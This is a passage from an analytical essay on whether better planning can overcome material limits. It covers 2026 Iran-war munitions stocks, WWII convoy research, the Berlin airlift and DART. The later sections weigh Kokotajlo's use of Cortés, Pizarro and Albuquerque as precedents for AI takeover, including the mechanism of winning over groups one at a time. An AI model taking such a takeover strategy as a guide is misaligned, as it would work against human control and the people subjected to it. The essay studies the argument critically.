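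After four days, 21 of the 35 munition types in the tally had healthy stocks and 14 were under strain, mainly interceptors and long-range missiles. The table gives CSIS's estimates for seven American missiles up to the April ceasefire, as Altman reports them. The replacement times come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS study published in May.

| Missile | Purpose | Stock before the war | Used by the ceasefire | Back to pre-war level |
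|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Long-range strike from ships | 3,100 | More than 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | Long-range strike from aircraft | More than 4,000 | More than 1,100 | Several months to a year |
| PrSM | Strike from ground launchers | Fewer than 100 | 40–70 | A few months |
| Patriot | Air and missile defence | 2,500 | 1,060–1,430 | Three years or more |
| THAAD | Defence against ballistic missiles | 400 | 190–290 | End of 2029 |
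| SM-3 | Missile defence from ships | 400 | Up to about 250 | Early 2029 |
| SM-6 | Air and missile defence from ships | 1,250 | 190–370 | Early 2029 |

The stocks are secret, so CSIS estimated them from budget documents and press reports. The uncertainty is greatest for the PrSM, a new missile. An Army official reportedly said the whole stock was gone, and Boot repeats this as fact. Other officials said some were left. The PrSM was among the quickest to replace, because the Army had so few and production was already rising.

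The limit on Tomahawks was different, because warships can't yet reload them at sea and have to return to port. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries 10 to 61. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, the roughly 1,000 fired may have been nearly all of those in the region. The fleet there may therefore have nearly run out while two-thirds of the national stockpile was still elsewhere.

By the ceasefire, the coalition had moved mostly to cheaper weapons. A JASSM costs $2.6 million, while an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000 and delivers the same 1,000-pound payload just as accurately. The bomb has a much shorter range, so planes can use it widely only after the enemy's air defences are destroyed. A small stock of advanced weapons can therefore achieve a lot if it clears the way for cheaper ones, as the coalition's expensive missiles did in the first days.

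The Patriot and THAAD interceptors had no such substitute. In July, after fighting resumed, CSIS estimated that the American stock of Patriots had fallen from 2,330 to between 759 and 827, and the THAAD stock from 452 to between 234 and 278, according to Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock*. That left roughly a third of the Patriots and somewhat more than half of the THAADs. The pre-war figures differ from those in the table because CSIS had revised them, which shows how rough the estimates are.

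### The state of the war in December 2026

The April ceasefire came after 39 days of bombing. In June, the United States and Iran reached a preliminary deal that allowed two months for negotiations, and AFP's *'Progress', say mediators, after Iran-US talks towards ending war* (2026) reported an encouraging start. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* covers a further agreement to stop attacks and let ships through the Strait of Hormuz. By July, however, the two countries were fighting again. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026) describes another round of talks in the autumn, through Qatari mediators, which produced altered proposals but no breakthrough.

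By early December the talks had stalled. According to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in March. The US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, while Iran claimed control of the strait and was still claiming attacks on ships there. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands* reports that Iran's foreign minister offered to return to talks and reopen the strait if Washington met seven demands.

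The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its commanders. The coalition then destroyed enough of Iran's air defences to fly over the country with short-range bombs. Within a week, Iran was launching 83 percent fewer drones and 90 percent fewer ballistic missiles than at the start. But Boot points out that the campaign neither toppled the regime nor secured its nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global energy crisis. Reopening the strait then became a further aim, which the United States had still not achieved in December.

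### Why the bombing did not settle the war

The coalition may have run short of munitions, Iran may have kept enough means to hit back, or the remaining aims may have been impossible to achieve by bombing. A bigger stockpile would have helped greatly in the first case, somewhat in the second and hardly at all in the third.

There is evidence that shortages mattered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) says that the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and that a lack of interceptors reportedly led President Trump to call off a major attack in July. As early as March, the Payne researchers wondered in their RUSI article whether depletion explained Trump's talk of winding the war down. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* warned in the spring that renewed bombing could use up the Patriot and THAAD interceptors within weeks.

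However, the worst forecasts were wrong, at least for the United States. The same Payne article predicted that American forces might run out of THAAD interceptors in about a month, yet in July they still had around 250. The forecast assumed that the very high early rate of use would continue, but Iran then fired less. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* accepts that shortage had reportedly become a major element in the president's decisions, but concludes that enough remained for any plausible scenario in the Iran war. In August, ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) reported a similar split between an alarmed official and analysts who thought the United States could return to full-scale war if it wanted to. These views are compatible, because a president may have enough interceptors for another month of fighting and still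 not want to use them up in Iran.

The interceptors mattered because Iran could retaliate. The most common version of its Shahed drone costs about $35,000, flies up to 1,500 miles and is small enough to hide from bombers. By CSIS's count, Iran launched about 500 ballistic missiles and over 2,000 drones in the first four days. Even after launches fell sharply, it was firing about 94 drones and 33 missiles a day. The attacks damaged aircraft, radars and civilian infrastructure around the Gulf. If the reports about July are right, the United States had plenty of bombs for a new attack but too few interceptors for Iran's reply, so the shortage and the threat of retaliation are largely the same explanation.

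Iran's retaliation did not stop the bombing, though. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, judged in July that Iran's attacks had failed to diminish American and coalition operations. Iran did much more damage by closing the strait, which hurt countries that were not fighting.

The limits of bombing best explain the outcome of the first 39 days. The coalition had enough weapons to hit thousands of targets and kill much of the leadership, yet the government survived. More Tomahawks would have destroyed more buildings, but missiles can't take charge of uranium or replace a government. Boot quotes James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary: "Targetry never makes up for a lack of strategy." A shortage of weapons probably explains some of the American caution since July, but it doesn't explain why the opening campaign failed to achieve these aims. The blockade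 may yet get concessions that the bombing did not.

The war supports part of premise 2 of the argument about AI. If the accounts of Maven are accurate, AI helped one side find and strike targets faster than its staff could before. But faster targeting did not give that side political control of a much weaker country. An AI in charge of the whole war might have chosen other aims, or foreseen the closure of the strait and decided not to attack. Maven and Claude had a much narrower job, so the result is weak evidence of how well such an AI would do.

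### The risk in the next war

Analysts worried less about Iran than about a later war with China. CSIS concluded in April that the United States could keep fighting Iran, but that its stocks, already too small for a war with China, had shrunk further. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) covers a November CSIS report with the same warning. The effects had already reached Asia. The United States had paused arms sales to Taiwan, and Japan had reportedly heard that its 400 Tomahawks might arrive late.

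It is harder to judge how much this weakens deterrence. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* favours larger stocks but argues that nobody can show what the minimum is. It lists four other uncertainties that would matter more in such a war, beginning with who strikes first and how well. Park adds that China has no recent combat experience, while American forces have just shown great skill.

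More money can't close the gap quickly. After Congress approves an order, the Pentagon needs several months to sign a contract. The first missile can then take 36 months or more, and the rest of the batch another year, for a total of about 52 months. A single company makes the engines for most American cruise missiles, and a single plant in Utah makes ammonium perchlorate, the oxidiser in solid rocket fuel. The plant's capacity is not what makes missiles slow to replace. By FPRI's figures, replacing everything fired in the first four days would take 6.7 percent of its annual capacity, or about 24 days' work. FPRI still calls the plant the biggest vulnerability, and an accident there would be a disaster.

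Manufacturers plan to raise yearly production of Patriot interceptors from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030, and of THAAD interceptors from 96 to 400. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* forecasts that cheap new weapons will arrive in quantity before most of the advanced ones. The United States has already copied Iran's Shahed drone at the same price, $35,000 apiece. The copies carry only 40-pound warheads, and American forces had too few to match Iran's salvos. Ukraine, a much poorer country, planned to build seven million drones of all kinds in 2026.

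Some of the delay came from poor planning rather than slow factories. Before the war, the Army's chief of staff had warned that interceptors would be in short supply into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. Yet in late March manufacturers were still waiting for funded orders, and the only American plant making the main military high explosives had not been told to increase output. In November the government's auditor found that the Pentagon had no "overarching plan" to monitor and replenish its munitions, as Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026) reports.

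Crews could also have made the existing stock last longer. Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf were astonished at how freely the coalition's air defences fired, in some cases using eight Patriot missiles on one drone. CSIS says American crews rarely used such expensive missiles on cheap drones, though the Gulf states may have done so early on. During the earlier campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, sailors used fewer of their most expensive interceptors as they got better at shooting down drones and missiles with cheaper weapons.

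## When better planning raised the limits

Better analysis has sometimes got far more out of ships and aircraft that a country already had. *Operational research*, the scientific study of how to use existing forces, grew up in Britain around the Second World War, and one of its early successes was in air attacks on U-boats. British aircraft were dropping depth charges set to explode 100 to 150 feet down, about as deep as a U-boat could get in the 50 seconds between diving and the aircraft's arrival. *Blackett's War*, McCue's review of a book of the same name, describes how the physicist E. J. Williams saw the flaw in this. A U-boat with that much warning would also have moved sideways, so the aircrew would probably miss it at any depth. They could aim accurately only at boats that had been slow to dive and were still near the surface. Shallower settings and tighter patterns greatly increased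 the proportion of successful attacks, with the same planes and explosives.

### Convoy size in the Battle of the Atlantic

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships. The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous, so it preferred about 40 ships and allowed no more than 60. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who ran the Admiralty's operational research, had his team check this belief against two years of records. Weapons and Warfare reports that convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5 percent of their ships, while convoys averaging 54 had lost 1.1 percent. That is about 0.8 ships per smaller convoy and 0.6 per larger one.

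*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter from an American analysis of the campaign, covers 114 convoys in a single dangerous area, the western North Atlantic, over nine months. They lost about one ship each on average, whether they had 10 to 29 ships or 50 to 69, and the number of escorts hardly varied. Limiting the comparison to one area and period partly addresses the possibility that large convoys sailed at safer times or on safer routes.

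Blackett's team explained the pattern by splitting a ship's risk into three chances: that U-boats would find the convoy, that one would get past the escorts, and that it would then sink that particular ship. U-boats were about as likely to find a small convoy as a large one. A U-boat that got past the escorts sank about the same number of ships from either, because even a small convoy held more targets than a U-boat could attack.

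The chance of getting past the escorts depended on the gaps between them, and here geometry favoured large convoys. Merchant ships fill an area, but escorts guard only its edge. If a convoy is roughly circular and each of its $N$ ships takes up an area $a$, the perimeter is

$$P = 2\sqrt{\pi a N}$$

so four times as many ships have only twice the perimeter. The old rule gave each convoy three escorts, plus one for every ten merchant ships. Suppose each ship takes up 0.2 square miles.

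| Convoy | Escorts | Perimeter (miles) | Perimeter per escort (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ships | 5, by the old rule | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 60 ships | 9, by the old rule | 12.3 | 1.4 |
| 60 ships | 15, from three convoys of 20 | 12.3 | 0.8 |

Combining three convoys of 20 therefore either narrows the gaps considerably or keeps them the same and frees six warships for other work. Even with the same gaps, combining the convoys greatly reduces losses. If each convoy loses one ship, losses fall from three ships in 60 (5 percent) to one in 60 (1.7 percent).

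Big convoys also delayed ships, which waited longer for the convoy to assemble and for a berth at their destination. If a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port on each voyage, another five days in port reduce the cargo it delivers in a year by about a sixth.

The discovery required very little that was new. McCue says the statistics came first and another analyst worked out the geometry afterwards. Waters, a former naval staff historian, adds in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (2023) that the evidence had been in the Admiralty's basement since 1918. Waters found that convoys averaging 7.5 ships that year had lost ships at exactly twice the rate of convoys averaging 15, and thinks Blackett's team could have used those files to establish the rule in hours, a year earlier than it did.

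### What larger convoys achieved

After weeks of argument, the Admiralty changed its orders in spring 1943, and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing the Atlantic. U-boats had sunk 108 ships in March, but they sank about 50 in May and 20 in June. McCue credits the larger convoys with greatly reducing losses.

We can't tell how much of the fall came from larger convoys, because so much else changed that spring. *The Battle of the Atlantic*, a chapter of Britain's official naval history, credits small aircraft carriers, very long-range aircraft, and new groups of warships that reinforced threatened convoys. familyheritage.ca's *Numbers are Essential* adds that Allied codebreakers had been reading the U-boats' messages again since December. One battle could also distort a month's figures. *Convoys*, a table of monthly statistics, shows that U-boats sank 15 of the 461 ships in the North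 Atlantic convoys that arrived in January 1943, nearly all of them from a single convoy, ONS 154.

Blackett's original comparison is better evidence than the fall in losses, because it covers large and small convoys from the same two years. Taken at face value, it implies that enlarging convoys from 32 ships to 54 would cut the loss rate by more than half without adding warships.

The gain also depended on how the Germans fought. U-boat commanders tried to slip between the escorts and pick off ships at close range. British analysts worried that U-boats might instead stay outside the escorts and fire long-range torpedoes into the convoy as a whole. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) shows that the geometry of large convoys would then have favoured the attacker. Seen from the side, a convoy four times as large is twice as dense, so each torpedo is twice as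 likely to hit. In the paper's simulation of an attack on convoy SC107, long-range fire sank 1.81 ships per U-boat present, against 1.07 in the real battle.

That result is for one convoy, in a model where the escorts do very little. But Lloyd and colleagues also found that ten U-boats took 238 torpedoes to sea on 17 patrols and fired only 12 percent of them. Another 47 percent came home unused on boats whose packs had attacked convoys. Germany could have done much better with the same U-boats, but it had no comparable research effort to work out how.

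### The Berlin airlift, 1948–49

In late June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin, and the Western powers decided to supply the city's more than two million inhabitants by air. Daily Dose Documentary's *The Berlin Airlift* puts the original plan at 3,476 tons a day, while American officials worked with a minimum of 4,500 and raised it to 5,620 for the winter. More than two-thirds of the cargo was coal, according to the totals in RAF100 Schools' *The Berlin Airlift facts and figures*.

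| Month | Delivered (short tons, rounded) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | 69,000 | 2,200 |
| August | 119,000 | 3,800 |
| September | 140,000 | 4,700 |
| October | 148,000 | 4,800 |
| November | 114,000 | 3,800 |
| December | 141,000 | 4,600 |
| January 1949 | 172,000 | 5,500 |
| February | 152,000 | 5,400 |
| March | 196,000 | 6,300 |
| April | 235,000 | 7,800 |
| May | 251,000 | 8,100 |

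Fog caused the drop in November. The Soviets lifted the blockade on 12 May. By then, according to USAFE's *Last USAF flight of the Berlin Airlift*, the planes were on some days bringing in more than road, water and rail together had before the blockade.

General William Tunner, who had run the wartime airlift over the Himalayas, took charge at the end of July. On 13 August, in low cloud and rain, a queue of planes waiting to land built up above Berlin while others crashed or burst tyres on the runway. Tunner then made every flight follow instrument rules in all weathers, at a fixed height and speed, with about three minutes between planes. They flew in along the northern and southern air corridors and out along the central one. A pilot who missed a landing had to take the cargo home, because circling to try again would hold up the planes behind.

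Crews stayed beside their planes while teams of Berliners unloaded the cargo. Weather officers and snack vans came to the crews. Air Mobility Command's *The Berlin Airlift* describes scheduled maintenance, with checks every 20 flying hours, a major inspection at 200 hours and an overhaul in the United States at 1,000.

The landing interval shows why method and equipment are hard to separate. One plane every three minutes makes 480 landings a day, which delivers 1,680 tons if the planes are twin-engined C-47s carrying 3.5 tons each, or 4,800 tons if they are four-engined C-54s carrying 10 tons each. Using one type of plane also made the timetable easier to keep, much as running all trains at one speed helped the Soviet railways.

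A rough calculation can still separate the effect of greater fleet capacity from that of more trips per plane. On 20 July 1948 the Americans had 54 C-54s and 105 C-47s, which could lift about 900 tons if each flew once. They were delivering about 1,500 tons a day, according to HistoryNet's mid-July figure, or 1.65 full loads per plane per day. By the following April they had around 225 C-54s, which could lift 2,250 tons at once, and were delivering 6,300 tons a day, or 2.8 loads per plane. American deliveries had therefore grown 4.2 times, with greater capacity accounting for a factor of 2.5 and more trips per plane for a factor of 1.7.

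The extra planes alone could have met the 4,500-ton minimum but not the winter target, and better methods alone would have met neither. If the April fleet had flown only 1.65 loads a day, it would have delivered 3,700 tons, and the 1,500 the British were bringing by then would have raised the total to about 5,200. If the July fleet had flown 2.8 loads a day, it would have delivered about 2,500 tons. With the 500 the British were adding, the total would have been about 3,000, a third below the minimum.

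The factor of 1.7 also overstates the effect of planning, because it includes the gains from more crews and mechanics, better landing radar, new runways and a third Berlin airport, which thousands of Berliners built in about three months. But some of the increase did come from better planning. Tunner moved many planes to bases in the British zone, about half as far from Berlin as Frankfurt was, and estimated that two planes there could do the work of three at Frankfurt.

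On 16 April 1949 the Berlin airlift delivered a record 12,941 tons in 24 hours. This was about two-thirds above the month's daily average, but it was a one-day effort for which Tunner had stockpiled coal, and the planes carried almost nothing else.

The airlift also depended on Soviet restraint, since Soviet pilots harassed the planes but did not shoot them down. When the German air force tried to supply the encircled Sixth Army at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43, it delivered about 100 of the 500 tons a day the army asked for. It had too few transport planes, and Soviet fighters and anti-aircraft guns kept destroying them.

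### DART and the build-up for the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The American-led coalition began bombing five and a half months later, on 17 January 1991, and attacked on the ground on 24 February. By then the United States had about half a million troops in the region. Pagonis and Krause (1992), in *Operational Logistics and the Gulf War*, put the distance at 8,000 miles by air and more than 10,000 by sea, and count over 10,000 flights and 500 ships. Pagonis, who ran supply for the campaign, could use large Saudi ports and airfields.

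Most of the heavy equipment went by sea. A 10,000-mile voyage takes about 25 days at 17 mph, a typical speed for a cargo ship. Moving half a million troops would take 100 days even at the surge rate of 5,000 a day that Pagonis and Krause mention.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), a program for planning movements like this. A deployment plan lists every unit, its equipment, where it starts and when it has to arrive. DART let planners edit the list on screen, simulate the flow through ports and airfields, see where it would jam, and try again. According to the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, items of cargo and people at a time, and produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks with older methods.

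The textbook also repeats DARPA's best-known claim about the program, that this one application more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. In one version, DART repaid the money within months, and in another, by 1995. The usual accounts don't include a calculation, and DARPA had an obvious interest in a favorable answer. The claim is hard to check because so little about the supply effort reached the public record. Will and Wheeler (1993) sent 59 written requests to Air Force agencies for their thesis on the subject, *The Logistics of Waging War 1982*, and got eight replies.

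The claim could still be true. The war cost about $61 billion, so if DARPA's research had cost a billion, a saving of less than 2 percent would have covered it. But that would be a saving of money, and we could infer little about speed from it. The developers had a prototype ready only late in 1990, when the build-up was already well under way. Turning weeks of planning into hours helps most when a commander changes the plan, as President Bush did in November when he ordered another corps from Germany, but it doesn't shorten the voyage.

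### Slack

How much planning can recover depends on *slack*, the difference between what equipment delivers now and what it could deliver with the best methods. If a fleet delivers a fraction $u$ of its possible maximum, perfect planning can multiply deliveries by at most $1/u$. A fleet at 50 percent can at most double its deliveries, while one at 90 percent can add only 11 percent. The Red Ball Express carried 85 percent of what its lorries could have carried at their average round-trip time, so without faster trips, better scheduling could have added at most 18 percent.

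This measure is hard to apply because nobody knows the maximum in advance. In 1942 the Atlantic escorts were all busy, and the Admiralty saw no slack. Blackett found some by questioning a rule whose origin nobody could remember. A much better analyst might find slack where everyone else sees none, which counts in favour of premise 2, that AI will get far more than its opponents from the same means. But better planning multiplies the resources already there, so a state with a large fleet gains more from it than an agent with a few lorries.

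Spare capacity also helps only if someone agrees to use it. In February 1943 Blackett calculated how much one long-range Liberator bomber could help the convoys (MacKay, 2023, *Slide-Rule Strategy*). Threatened convoys lost 1.74 ships a day without air cover and 0.63 with it, a saving of about 1.1 ships for every 3.9 flights. A Liberator lasted about 45 flights over the Atlantic, so it would save around 13 ships. It would also sink about one U-boat, saving perhaps three more. Arthur Harris, who commanded the bombing of Germany, dismissed the benefit as negligible and wanted the bombers for his own campaign.

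MacKay thinks the naval and air staffs accepted Blackett's reasoning, but McCue says the analysis made no headway and the bombers came only when the Americans insisted. At the end of March the Allies agreed to provide 255 Liberators for the North Atlantic, but by mid-April no more than 41 very long-range aircraft were in service there. Most of the delay came from argument and from preparing the aircraft, since American factories were already building Liberators in large numbers.

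### When analysis calls for new equipment

British air defence before the war is a harder test because the analysis depended on equipment that did not yet exist. A committee under the scientist Henry Tizard first met in January 1935 to look for a way to stop bombers. Within weeks, a government radio laboratory calculated that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect it, and confirmed this with a BBC transmitter and a hired van of instruments. According to Waters, the committee first saw radar demonstrated that July.

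Britain then had to build masts, transmitters and receivers, lay telephone lines and train operators. By September 1939, after more than four years of work, it had about 20 stations covering its southern and eastern coasts. In 1940 these stations let fighters wait on the ground until a raid was coming, instead of wearing out engines and pilots on patrol. Radar therefore saved the fighter force a great deal of wasted effort, but the original calculation had done nothing to shorten the years of construction this required.

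## Conquest with other people's resources: Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

A force far from home can sometimes do without a supply line by getting food, labour and soldiers from local people. Alexander got them from cities that surrendered to him. Much smaller Spanish forces did the same in Mexico and Peru in the early sixteenth century, and some writers on AI now treat those conquests as the best historical evidence that a weak newcomer can take over quickly.

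### Mexico, 1519–21

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, about a dozen horses and a few cannon. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake about 400 km inland by his route, and its rulers took tribute from several million people.

Cortés could not have fed an army from the coast. Mexico had no draught animals, so porters carried everything. At 25 km a day, the journey would have taken 16 days. A porter carrying 23 kg of food and eating 1.36 kg a day, the ration of a Roman soldier, would have eaten 22 kg on the way. Weapons were easier to supply. In 1521 Cortés had ten hundredweight of gunpowder, which a little over twenty porters could have carried.

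The expedition nearly ended in its first few months. In September 1519 it began fighting Tlaxcala, a confederacy that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. After several battles Cortés had only about 250 Spaniards, ten wounded horses and fewer than a hundred local warriors, according to the historian Ross Hassig in *Xicotencatl*. Food and ammunition were running out, and Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans were winning. But their losses were heavy, their rulers disagreed about the war, and they had seen what the Spaniards could do in battle. Armies in central Mexico used similar weapons and rarely broke each other's lines, but Spanish horsemen and cannon could open a gap for a large Tlaxcalan army to pour through. The rulers ordered their general to stop fighting and made an alliance with Cortés.

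With Tlaxcalan help, Cortés entered Tenochtitlan that November, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for months. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who captured Narváez in a night attack and recruited his men. Cortés returned to the capital with about 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcalans, but the city was turning against him because his deputy had massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The inhabitants stopped supplying food, raised the bridges and drove the Spaniards out on 30 June. Cortés lost two-thirds of his men, according to the American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas*.

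Tlaxcala took the survivors in, but on harder terms. The survivors complained that they had to buy food and water with the gold they had carried out of the city (Fitch 2004, *The Reconquest of Mexico*). The Tlaxcalan rulers also demanded lordship over three neighbouring cities.

Their people then cut the timber for thirteen small warships, which Cortés needed to control the lake. In his account, reproduced in *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* (Fitch, 2004), more than 8,000 local people worked every day for fifty days on the canal for launching the ships. His own men would have needed more than fourteen months to supply those 400,000 days of labour.

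The final siege of Tenochtitlan lasted from 26 May to 13 August 1521. Cortés had counted 86 horsemen, 118 archers and musketeers, and a little over 700 other infantry. In his own account, extracted in the American Historical Association's *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*, he says more than 80,000 allies joined one attack. An army of that size eats about 109 tonnes of food a day, nearly all of it for the allies. The anthropologist Eric Wolf, quoted in a mailing-list post, *The Abandonment of the Amerindian allies and the new plan*, credits the allies with providing, carrying and preparing this food and keeping the route to the coast open.

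### Peru, 1532–72

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire had perhaps ten million people, but an epidemic had swept through it and two brothers had just fought over the throne. Osprey Publishing's *The Inca Civil War* calls their conflict the first civil war in Inca history. The winner, Atahualpa, let the Spaniards approach because they claimed to come in peace. The Spaniards ambushed his followers at Cajamarca and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca factions.

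The Inca state had already solved the supply problem. It had no money, so it collected goods directly, and *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) describes buildings stacked with food and cloth. Anyone whom local officials obeyed could draw on such stores. In January 1533 Pizarro's brother Hernando set out with a party on a march of about four months. On the second day a local lord gave them all the food and porters they needed, according to a soldier's account summarised in *Anexos* (Universidad Peruana de Ciencias Aplicadas, 2023).

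This arrangement broke down in 1536, when Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled. He besieged Cuzco for most of a year with more than 100,000 troops. The defenders, whom TheCollector's *The Inca Empire* puts at 196 Spaniards and 500 local allies, held out. But an Inca general wiped out three cavalry forces sent to relieve them, more than 160 men in all, according to Weapons and Warfare. Pizarro had captured Atahualpa with about that many. The relief forces also had horses and steel, but the Incas now expected a fight and could choose where to have it. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

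### The Indian Ocean, 1506–15

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the main ports. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, often with local allies, and his opponents also had guns, in some battles more than he did.

Albuquerque relied on borrowed resources much less than Cortés or Pizarro. He got more reinforcements and support from home, and he attacked places that ships could reach rather than trying to govern the empires inland. His ships could refit and take on food at a captured port, so each conquest helped to supply the next.

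### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used the three conquests to respond to a view he had heard from Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and others. On this view, taking over the world requires more power than everyone else has combined, so anyone attempting it must start out very strong or grow much faster than the rest of the world. In the 2014 reading group, Christiano's doubts about the billion-dollar team rested on the same idea.

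Kokotajlo argued that the conquistadors won even though they controlled a tiny share of the world's resources and their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not enormously so. They also knew little about the places they invaded and kept fighting one another. He concluded that if people could do this, a small AI taking over the world "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than many suppose.

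A few months later, in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo explained how he thinks such takeovers work. The conqueror beats or wins over one group at a time, uses each group's soldiers against the next, and becomes the leader whom people expect others to follow. Cortés's force grew from 500 to more than 80,000, about seven doublings, and he did not have to ship in, arm or feed most of it. One commenter compared this to an epidemic, in that once the conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer.

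Kokotajlo said at the outset that he was not a historian and had relied on Wikipedia. Most of his numbers hold up.

| | Kokotajlo | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniards at the siege of Tenochtitlan | About 1,000 | Just over 900 (Fitch) |
| Their cannon | 16 | 18 (Fitch) |
| Allied warriors | 80,000–200,000 | More than 80,000 in one attack (American Historical Association); one army of 60,000 (Hassig) |
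| Aztec forces relative to the Spaniards who landed | About 1,000 to 1 | 160–600 to 1, by his own estimate of 80,000–300,000 Aztec warriors |
| Spanish forces destroyed in Manco's rebellion | Four columns | Three relief forces (Weapons and Warfare) |

The figures for allied and Aztec warriors are the least reliable, since most come from Spanish participants who had no way of counting them. But even 60,000 allies would have outnumbered the Spaniards 66 to one.

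Kokotajlo made a more important error about reinforcements. He wrote that the conquests were more or less completed without support from home, and that Cortés was cut off from resupply. JoshuaFox had said much the same in the 2014 reading group, and Kokotajlo later credited him with the basic idea. But before the siege, Cortés reminded his men that they had reached the lake with only forty horses, and that ships had since brought more horses, men and arms. *Monarquía indiana*, Juan de Torquemada's seventeenth-century history, mentions four ships from Santo Domingo with 200 men and 80 horses, though 80 looks too high given a total of 86 horses. Hassig puts the Spanish dead by the summer of 1520 at more than 865. With the 900 who fought in 1521, nearly 1,800 Spaniards must have served under Cortés, over three times as many as landed with him.

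Little of this support was planned. Narváez, for example, had come to arrest Cortés. But Spain had spent 25 years building colonies in the Caribbean, which had ships, horses and men looking for a fortune. The allies supplied most of what the army needed, and the small quantity of things they couldn't make came by sea.

Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, which is also too early. Albuquerque's attack on Aden failed that year, and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515.

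It is also debatable whether the technological advantage was modest. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had iron, horses, guns or ocean-going ships. Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cotton, that their guns took about two minutes to reload, and that they came close to annihilation several times. He is right, but the gap was still much wider in the Americas than in the Indian Ocean. The claim that a small lead is enough best fits Albuquerque, who conquered the least territory of the three.

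Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have since used the comparison in a paper on national security, *Superintelligence Strategy*. They suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might stand as little chance as the Aztecs did against the conquistadors. They use the conquest to illustrate a state's irresistible power, whereas Kokotajlo chose it because the conquistadors' power was far from irresistible. The history fits his reading better, since the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital in 1520.

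### Disease

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, objected that smallpox and other Old World diseases, not technology or cunning, had brought down the American empires. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew the caveat after reading three histories.

Kokotajlo's best argument is the order of events. Smallpox came to Mexico with Narváez's expedition and reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520. By then Cortés had already won over the Tlaxcalans and ruled the city through Moctezuma. The epidemic also hit both sides, killing the new Aztec ruler, Cuitlahuac, and Maxixcatl, Cortés's main supporter among the rulers of Tlaxcala. Kokotajlo adds that even if disease had cut Aztec strength by nine-tenths, the Spaniards who landed would still have been hugely outnumbered. Barnett doubts that a society that lost nine-tenths of its people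 would keep even a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command would collapse.

The order of events proves less than Kokotajlo claims. Cortés gained and lost control of Tenochtitlan before the epidemic, and took it for good only afterwards. So he could find allies without the help of smallpox, but nobody can say whether they would have won without it. Kokotajlo tested his claims against William Prescott's nineteenth-century history in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, and put Cortés's chances without disease at more than 10 percent and possibly more than 50. In Peru the epidemic mattered earlier, because it helped start the civil war that Pizarro found.

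### The allies' own aims

Historians have a different complaint, that stories about brilliant conquistadors leave out the people who did most of the fighting. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* summarizes the historian Matthew Restall's view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples. In *Native conquistadors*, the archaeologist David Carballo (2021) also rejects the opposite myth that the Tlaxcalans were traitors, since they were an independent people fighting an old enemy.

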